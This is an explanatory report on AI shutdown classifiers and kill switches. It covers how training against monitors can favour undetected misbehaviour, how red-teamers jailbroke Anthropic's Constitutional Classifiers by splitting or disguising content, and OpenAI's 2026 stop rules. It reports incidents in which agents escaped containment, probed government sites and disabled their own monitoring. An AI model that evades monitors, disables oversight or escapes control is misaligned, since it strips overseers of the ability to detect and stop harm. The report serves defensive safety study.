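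Choosing among finished versions is gentler still. Picking the best of 10 independently trained versions is best-of-n sampling with models in place of replies, and the formula gives a KL divergence of only 1.4. But selection can still favour versions whose misbehaviour goes undetected. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, an online essay, divides the models that training might produce into good ones (with probability G), ones whose misbehaviour a monitor detects (D), and ones whose misbehaviour it misses (U). If selection removes only the detectable ones, the probability of undetected misbehaviour rises from U to U/(G + U). With G = 60%, D = 30% and U = 10%, it rises to 14%, while the probability of a good model rises from 60% to 86%.

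Training on the flags could do better than this if it also made the model behave well in cases the monitor can't detect. Suppose it multiplies the ratio of good models to undetected ones by R. The risk of undetected misbehaviour falls only if

R > (1 − U) / G

which is 1.5 in this example. The more often the monitor raises flags across versions, the higher R has to be. Nobody can currently measure R with any confidence, because that would require a way to identify the misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

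### Using detectors in training with less damage

Some developers may accept the risk, because leaving known misbehaviour in a model is also dangerous. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise. A probe on the model's activations flagged replies that looked deceptive. A trusted labeller judged these, and a cheaper one judged the rest. Their judgements were used to train a reward model, and the language model received only the reward model's scores. The probe was set to flag 99% of deceptive replies in the original data, but after training, 34% of a 1-billion-parameter model's replies were both deceptive and unflagged. This share could not have exceeded 1% if the probe had still caught 99% of deceptive replies.

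The share fell to 14% for a model with 405 billion parameters, so the method seems to improve with scale. But the probe's accuracy depended on its training data. When set to catch 90% of deceptive replies, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest replies from a Llama model. Probes trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14%, far too many for a shutdown trigger.

Other methods try to catch exploitation as it develops. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find a reward model's weaknesses and another to recognise replies that exploit them, then reduce the reward for such replies during RLHF. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies for a model that had learned to exploit its reward. All of them brought exploitation below 20%, but only penalising detected exploitation and removing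 examples of it from earlier training data preserved the model's real performance. Penalties and reduced rewards both make a detector part of the training signal, so the model may eventually learn to exploit the detector too.

### Keeping the classifier out of training

A developer can avoid most of this pressure by never letting the shutdown classifier's verdicts affect training. The model's harmful outputs are then not especially likely to be ones the classifier misses, and the classifier's measured detection rate remains a fair estimate as long as the test outputs resemble the model's own. In the discussion below the essay on scheming monitors, one commenter recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible, because training against a monitor also removes a way to measure misbehaviour. One reply is that training on what a monitor finds is defensible if the harm is frequent and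 minor, since seeing the same failure repeatedly is of little use.

A signal that developers mean to keep out of training can enter it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, smaller error of this kind. Anthropic disclosed the errors itself and did not rely much on the written reasoning in its risk assessment. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have revealed the larger error. That check would have had about a 0.02% chance of missing it, but at least a 99% chance of missing the smaller error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes.

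Even if a developer never trains a model against the shutdown classifier, training can still indirectly push the model toward evading it. A developer who trains against one classifier and reserves another for shutdown relies on the two having different weaknesses, but Liu and colleagues' models misled judges whose scores were never used in their training. The reserved classifier can also influence the next model if the developer trains that model on outputs the classifier let through.

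## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under red-teaming

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers in commercial use, so tests of them provide more direct evidence than tests of spam filters, image classifiers or reward models. Anthropic has red-teamed them (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard) by offering hundreds of people money to get harmful answers past them. The testers could see replies and blocks but not the classifiers' weights or gradients, so the results show what people have achieved with black-box access.

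### Written rules and synthetic examples

The developers start with two plain-English lists, one of harmful topics and one of harmless topics. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons lists, for instance, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. The harmless list keeps the classifier from flagging everything that mentions chemistry.

A language model that doesn't refuse harmful requests then writes questions on every listed topic, with both harmful and harmless replies. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known attacks, and add newly generated attacks as well as harmless requests from contractors. When a new danger comes up, they can change the lists and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

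The classifier therefore learns to recognise harmful text from examples written by another language model, the generating model. This probably helps it recognise ordinary harmful outputs from a governed model related to the generating model, since related models tend to write alike. The training gives less assurance about harmful outputs in a form that the generating model never produced.

The output classifier must also judge a reply before it is complete. Let y be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p(k) be the classifier's estimate after k tokens. Training minimises

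λ·N + Σ E(y, p(k)), summed over every k from 1 to T

where T is the length of the reply, and E is −log p(k) for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p(k)) for a harmless one. N measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token, which keeps it from losing its grasp of language, and the constant λ sets how much this counts. The sum rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful reply early.

Because a reply's highest score decides whether it is stopped, Sharma and colleagues replace p(k) in the sum with

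(1 − ω)·p(k) + ω·max(p(1), …, p(k))

and raise ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If they used the maximum from the start, only the highest-scoring token would shape the weights, which can make training unstable.

### The 2025 prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested prototype classifiers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The testers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, and the programme paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on red-teaming, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

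The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic concentrates on these because someone building a weapon needs many correct answers. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as an unguarded model, and no tester got answers that detailed to more than six questions across all their reports.

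These results may overstate what the testers achieved. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected points. A long answer could score well without being very useful, and the best reports mostly exploited this weakness. But the results may also understate what the testers could have achieved with more incentive, because the rewards gave them little reason to improve an attack once it reached half the detail.

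The universal standard also doesn't show how often testers succeeded on individual questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half the detail, but more than 30 answered the easiest. If a single harmful output from a governed model could do serious damage, the success rate on single questions would be more relevant.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to measure what each safeguard contributed. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The rate was 14% with safety training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added too. The output classifier caught about three quarters of the harmful answers that the other safeguards let through. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many testers had changed the questions so much that they no longer asked for anything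 harmful.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. It therefore achieved its good record at a threshold too strict for any company to use in a product, let alone for a trigger that shuts down a whole job.

### A cheaper version and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that was practical to run, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the classifiers. On generated attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations compared with the model alone, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. An increase of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, nearly all of them false alarms because harmful requests are so rare. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

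In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

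Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated repeatedly flagged accounts and retrained the classifiers on what it found. Still, the classifiers held out for only five days against a few hundred people with unlimited attempts.

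### Four systems, 21 serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in their January 2026 study. The oldest has separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 version. The second has a single exchange classifier, and the third has two in sequence, a small one and a larger one. The fourth, the production system, uses a probe instead of the small classifier.

An attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers that score at least half as high as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The rates and intervals in the table are calculated from the reported counts.

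| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail. Testers had found four such attacks on the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

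The bounty programme found no universal attack on the two-stage system either. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists, including for the production system.

### How far the counts support the ranking

The intervals show how little a handful of discoveries can establish. Suppose testers find serious vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate. The chance of finding exactly k is then

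P(k) = e^(−m)·mᵏ / k!

where m is the number one would expect to find. Testers found one vulnerability in the production system. The lower end of the interval is the m at which finding one or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m = 0.025

The upper end is the m at which finding one or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

e^(−m)·(1 + m) = 0.025, so m = 5.57

Dividing both by 198 gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower, and the range includes the oldest system's estimated rate of 0.0187.

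A direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. The oldest system and the production system had 14 serious vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally hard to beat, there would be about a 15% chance that the production system had at most one of the 14. The same calculation for the exchange classifier and the oldest system gives 25%. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least this much better than the oldest system's would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs as a group are probably harder to beat, but the counts do not show which of them is best.

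Settling that would take far more testing. If the true rates of the two-stage and production systems equaled the estimates, each system would need about 7.6 million queries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because one tester often tries many variations of the same idea. The tests also used different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before the last two tests. It gave testers in those two tests sample questions with grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000. The sample questions and larger reward should have made the testers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

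Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest discovery took longer for the production system (30 hours) than for any other. But that system had only one discovery, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if both systems are equally hard to beat.

The savings in computing are much better established than the gains in robustness. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the separate classifiers, but the two-stage system needed 27.8% as much as the separate classifiers, and the production system 3.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the guarded model. The oldest system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the others refused between 0.036% and 0.050%.

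### Reading the reply in context

Testers got past the oldest system by splitting up harmful content or disguising it. Split-up content can look harmless to an input classifier because no single piece is alarming, but the model often puts the pieces back together in its reply. A disguised reply can look harmless to an output classifier even though the prompt makes its meaning clear. The exchange classifier checks the prompt and reply together.

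An output classifier estimates P(harm | reply), and an exchange classifier estimates P(harm | prompt, reply). If a disguised reply reads exactly like ordinary text, even the best possible output classifier can only give it the overall probability that such text is harmful, which is close to zero. An exchange classifier also uses the prompt, so it can raise the estimate to nearly 1 for the few harmful cases without raising it for the rest.

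Some of the exchange classifier's improvement over the older output classifier could come from its larger size rather than from seeing the prompt. It scored replies with a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was larger than the output classifier and accounts for the extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues did not test a larger output classifier without the prompt.

The advantage also depends on the prompt revealing the disguise. The prompt usually does when a user has to tell the model what to do, but it might not if a governed model produced harmful content without being asked.

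### Adding a probe

Like the output classifier, a probe has to score unfinished text. Two replies may begin with the same harmless words, and only one may go on to become harmful. If training gave each token the final verdict on its reply, it would push the score for this shared opening to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

w(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(k) is the probe's raw score at token k, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all tokens j. If three tokens have scores of −3, −2 and 4, their weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. The harmless opening hardly counts, and training concentrates on the passage that looks most harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply also gets a large weight, which suits a system in which one flag stops the reply.

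They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Only about 1.4% of the attacks got past it, almost as few as got past a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe did only about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. However, the newer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

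Pairing the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than pairing two separate classifiers. Two separate classifiers process the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The probe uses what the guarded model computed while processing the text, which apparently contains different information. The probe pairing worked better even though the probe was trained on a separate classifier's scores and could easily have copied that classifier's mistakes.

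Averaging helps more when errors are less alike. If the errors in two scores have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has a variance of

v·(1 + ρ) / 2

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. At 0.5, it removes 25%.

The production system weights the two raw scores almost equally:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

With a threshold of 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a final score of 0.65, so the system flags an exchange that the classifier alone would have passed. But a probe score of −1 and a classifier score of 1 give −0.10, so the system passes an exchange that the classifier alone would have flagged. A governed model would therefore sometimes need to fool only one of them, because a low score from one can cancel a moderately high score from the other.

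The probe also determines which exchanges the separate classifier checks, so a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low gets through without that second check. The first stage's low threshold makes such misses less likely, but the system still depends on a probe that reads the governed model's own activations.

Anthropic considers activations much harder for an attacker to manipulate than text. This is plausible when the attacker is a user, who can influence activations only through the prompt. It is less clear for a model after training, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probe detected far less deception after training than before. None of the Constitutional Classifier tests measured this.

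### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising content makes a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up requests and disguised the answers.

The loss is greater than it looks because a quarter of random guesses would be correct. If the model knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

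q + (1 − q)/4

By this measure, the model could normally answer about 66% of the questions without guessing, but only about 10% and 32% under the two attacks. If the answers were independent and lucky guesses did not count, an attacker who needed five correct answers in a row would get them 12% of the time from the model under normal conditions and 0.3% of the time under the less damaging attack.

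This loss of accuracy gives some protection even when the classifier misses an attack, particularly against harm that requires a long series of correct steps, but it matters little if the harmful output is short or simple. The large difference between the two attacks also suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find them. A more capable model may also lose less accuracy to the same disguise.

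### Later tests by governments and outside experts

Government testers have had more success than most bounty participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards.

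*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that AISI researchers, after months of development, beat Constitutional Classifiers with an automated attack whose only feedback was whether each query was flagged. A skilled attacker who can keep sending queries therefore does not need gradients. The paper adds that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may also be able to send fewer queries.

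UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase, but that every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. CNAS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

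The protection also covers only the topics the developers chose. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says his team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological weapons, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm on the same model. A governed model could cause harm outside the chosen topics, and good results on weapons questions would be weak evidence that a classifier would catch it.

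Anthropic has since extended the approach to hacking. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a probe and a separate classifier for cybersecurity. When they flag a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to a less capable model instead of ending the session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports several tests:

| Test | Attempts or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, on an older model with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | no universal attack, 2 successes on single tasks |
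| Private bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no success |
| Automated attacker, on Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | completed 5% of tasks |
| AISI, on Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two more days | answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

The private bounty had no successes in 2,000 tries, which is too few attempts to rule out a true success rate as high as about 1.5 per thousand. AISI called its results interim and did not reliably complete long tasks in the time it had. Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about five days trying to apply AISI's automated method to these safeguards. It found no universal attack but had some success with single questions.

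The automated attacker is the most like a governed model because it is a Claude model. But it could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it, which a governed model could not do after a shutdown. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which both had weaker safeguards, so the new classifiers made a large difference.

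The system card also shows that a correct flag can come late. On a test of hacking ability in which nobody was trying to hide anything, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), but only after an average of 27 turns. If a model can act during those turns, the detection rate doesn't measure how much it does before it is stopped.

Despite these tests, a dispute over Fable 5's safeguards began within days of its release. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly got past the safeguards, and these reports led the US government to restrict access and Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the problem narrow, but its severity remained contested. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the model returned, a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.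 That figure covers a known technique, and the classifier could perform quite differently against unknown ones.

Anthropic also says it gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, meaning the classifiers block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic can tolerate these false alarms because the less capable model still answers the user.

Outside testers had little success against the next version. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, Trajectory Labs reports finding no universal attack after about 74 hours of work and more than 6,500 requests. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on 2 of 200 questions.

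In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers obtained a working attack program, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Fable 5.1 had contributed material that Anthropic's rules allow and that was mostly harmless piece by piece. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time cannot be expected to flag harm that arises only when someone combines material from several conversations.

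Red-teaming a classifier cannot reveal that it is inactive on some systems, because the testers only use systems where it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not active on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Testers who could carry on after a block

Nearly all of these testers could keep trying after a block. Participants in the 2026 bounty programme for Fable 5 could not rewind a blocked conversation, but they could make another attempt. Cunningham and colleagues' counts depend on such repeated attempts, because they included only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. This was meant to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. The 198,000 attempts on the production system, which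 yielded one serious vulnerability, therefore include at least 9,900 refusals.

Few testers would have got far if the first refusal had ended their work. If each query independently has a 5% chance of being refused, a tester gets 19 queries through on average before the first refusal, and the chance of sending 100 without one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The fastest serious discovery on the production system took 30 hours.

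A tester in that position would send more cautious queries, so the actual refusal rate would probably be lower. But caution also makes it harder to find the classifier's weaknesses, as with the spam filters and image services. The published results do not show how many serious vulnerabilities the testers would have found if each had been allowed only one refusal.

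## OpenAI's automatic stops in 2026

A block in Anthropic's tests usually stopped one reply or ended one conversation. At OpenAI, an alarm from the monitors on its own research models can halt a whole training run. OpenAI announced new rules for these stops in August 2026, a month after agents it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

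The August rule set the 30-minute limit for checking an alarm. It applies when the monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, which pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are supposed to pause unless they have conclusive evidence that the alarm is false, even if they think it probably is.

Whether this is sensible depends on how many alarms are real. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a pause would then prevent, and C the cost of an unnecessary pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

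H / C > (1 − q) / q

In the made-up example of a million exchanges, only 0.94% of flags were correct. At that rate, a pause would be justified only if the harm it could prevent were more than 105 times the harm it would cause. If further checks remove enough false alarms that 20% of the flags reaching staff are real, four times is enough. The rule would be impractical if every flag from a first-stage classifier paged someone.

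The rule leaves the decision with people. OpenAI's wording places a duty on the teams and does not describe a timer that stops the job by itself, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the activity as "immediately halted" after 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start with the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of a monitor first detecting something, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets the targets.

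By November, the response to a flag depended on who was using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. The table draws on a detailed account of that document by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What a flag can lead to |
|---|---|
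| Research, in isolated environments | If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | A reviewing system sends potentially dangerous coding actions back to the employee |
| Public use | Classifiers block dangerous requests or actions, and investigators look for misuse afterwards, across several accounts if necessary |

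The broadest automatic stop thus applies at the stage where OpenAI trusts the model least. OpenAI says that during research it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm, and that many actions take place without anyone looking at each one. An internal safety group may review decisions at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### What monitoring and pausing cost

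OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a job needs, though the figure varies widely between jobs. A job that needs 100 units of computing would need 120 with monitoring, so monitoring would use a sixth of the total. eWeek reported that monitoring uses a fifth of a computing cluster, which is therefore too high, and the actual share is even lower if part of the cluster runs unmonitored work. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

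Even so, 20% is about twenty times the share Anthropic reported for its production classifiers. But Anthropic's classifiers score exchanges on a few dangerous topics, while OpenAI's investigators examine an agent's tool use and the full sequence of its activity.

Developers are tempted to monitor less when monitoring is expensive, and a classifier can't flag anything in a job it doesn't cover. Before the changes, OpenAI focused on the jobs it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The August rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a more advanced model, OpenAI required monitoring for every use with tools. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, it monitored all use of frontier models in research and by its own staff.

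Stopping also delays development. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company would resume only after confirming a fix and doing further red-teaming. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it expected to pause again as AI develops.

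These long pauses were management decisions, and companies can judge the same risks differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Runs would then stop by default unless there was a case for continuing, much as the 30-minute rule requires a reason not to pause. OpenAI calls full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power an aspiration, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

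### Thirty-five seconds from decision to stop

Control Room, OpenAI's switch for stopping research jobs, has a 35-second delay. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works whether or not a researcher's program includes a way to stop. The delay arises because the servers check whether a job still has permission to run, then reuse the answer for a short time before checking again. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

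How much a model can do in 35 seconds depends on how many copies are running. The table compares one agent with 10,000, the number OpenAI used for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. It uses an assumed rate of 50 tokens a second per agent.

| Time | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1,750 tokens | 17.5 million tokens |
| 30 minutes | 90,000 tokens | 900 million tokens |
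| 1 hour | 180,000 tokens | 1.8 billion tokens |

Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a reply between tokens, which suits harm in the text itself, such as instructions for a weapon. The switch's 35 seconds is long by comparison, but it is under 2% of the half hour staff have to check an alarm. A faster switch would hardly shorten a stop that waits for human review, and would help most when a flag stops the job without review.

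### A correct alarm without a stop, and a weakened monitor

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring correctly raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

No classifier was fooled in this incident. The alarm came, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. If the August rule applied to this alarm, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the behaviour starting, but it went on for roughly two hours longer. So after the flag, the automatic stop failed, and so did the people meant to back it up. A better classifier would not have prevented either failure. Control Room would prevent a repeat of the first if the fault lay in that job's stopping code, but it can't prevent the second,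 because its 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system triggers a stop.

TechSpot reports that after the failure, OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. Dropping a model because a monitor caught it weakly selects for versions the monitor does not catch, but doing so once puts little selection pressure on later models.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine work, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

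This is disabling, and again not evasion, because the agents did not need to know what the classifier would miss. They also may not have been trying to escape notice. OpenAI suggests that they were pursuing their tasks too persistently, though it says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring. The motive makes little difference to the design of a trigger, because the protection is gone either way.

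A trigger therefore has three places to fail. Let b be the probability that the monitor is running and its alarms can get through, m the share of harmful outputs that it misses while running, and s the probability that the stop fails after a flag. If these are independent, the chance that a harmful output doesn't lead to a stop is

1 − b·(1 − m)·(1 − s)

The figures below are made up, apart from the 5% miss rate carried over from the earlier example.

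| Case | Monitor working (b) | Missed (m) | Stop fails (s) | Harmful output not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100% | 5% | 1% | 5.95% |
| Much more reliable stop | 100% | 5% | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| Better classifier | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| Monitor off 5% of the time | 95% | 5% | 1% | 10.65% |

With these numbers, most of the risk comes from misses, and making the stop perfectly reliable would reduce it only slightly. If the stop failed half the time, improving it would matter more than reducing misses. The September failure doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times the stop worked.

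### How refineries and chemical plants do it

Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic shutdown systems, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite as the established model for an AI kill switch. A sensor measures a quantity such as tank pressure, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes if the reading exceeds it. A classifier, a threshold and a shutdown trigger are similar enough to these parts that the methods engineers use for industrial systems are useful, up to a point.

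Engineers rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it doesn't act when a dangerous condition calls for it. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts systems that are rarely called on into four levels:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

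If each harmful output counts as one demand, a trigger whose classifier misses 5% of them can't rate above the lowest level, however reliable its switch is. A run with several harmful outputs gives the classifier several chances to catch one. If it had three independent chances, each with a 5% miss rate, only about 1 run in 8,000 would go undetected. But a model that keeps producing one kind of harm may well get past the classifier each time for the same reason, so the share of undetected runs could be almost as high as the 5% for a single output.

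Regular testing matters because a shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, and a stuck valve looks just like a working one until somebody needs it. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every T years. Right after a test the chance of a fault is about zero, and by the next test it has risen to about λT, so on average

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

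A valve that sticks on average once in 50 years has a failure rate λ of 0.02 per year. With yearly testing, it fails about 1% of the times it is needed. Monthly testing cuts that twelvefold, to about 0.08%.

The stopping half of an AI trigger is well suited to repeated testing. An operator can start a harmless job, send a test flag through the live system and time how long the model's output takes to stop. If the stop failed 1% of the time, there would be only a 5% chance of 299 tests in a row all succeeding, so that many successes are good evidence that the failure rate is lower. A plant testing once a week would need almost six years to run 299 tests, but software could run them in a day. Including the people on call in some of the tests would also show whether they stop a job when the automatic stop fails.

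Testing the classifier half is harder. A plant's pressure sensor drifts or breaks at random, and a test catches the fault whichever tank the sensor is on. A classifier, however, misses the same text every time. To find these misses, the tester needs harmful outputs like those the governed model would produce, and further training can change those outputs. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes. The standard requires careful development and checking to address systematic failures, because a failure rate can't capture them. A classifier's misses are mostly systematic, so a measured miss rate is less stable than a valve's failure rate.

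Engineers also design processes so that many faults shut them down automatically. Air pressure may hold a valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air supply fails. Many sensors report their readings as a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes. A working sensor never sends zero, so the controller can detect a cut wire and shut the process down.

OpenAI built Control Room on the first of these principles, since model output stops if Control Room goes down. The October disclosures concern the sensor end. For a failure there to stop a job by default, the servers would have to refuse the job's next request unless they had recently received a signal that its monitor was running and its alerts were getting through. Removing the monitor would then end the job. The signal would have to come from a system that the agents can't edit.

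This causes unnecessary stops. If the monitor were unavailable 0.1% of the time, every job that depended on it would lose nearly nine hours a year, and more if restarting were slow. Industrial plants accept such losses because a missed shutdown can be far worse.

Stopping by default can't help against evasion, though, because a fooled classifier still sends a normal reading. It helps when a reading is missing, such as when a sensor's wire is cut.

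### Stops elsewhere in the computing stack

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that an AI system can be stopped at many levels, from chips and data centres to the software and network connections it acts through. Each level allows narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

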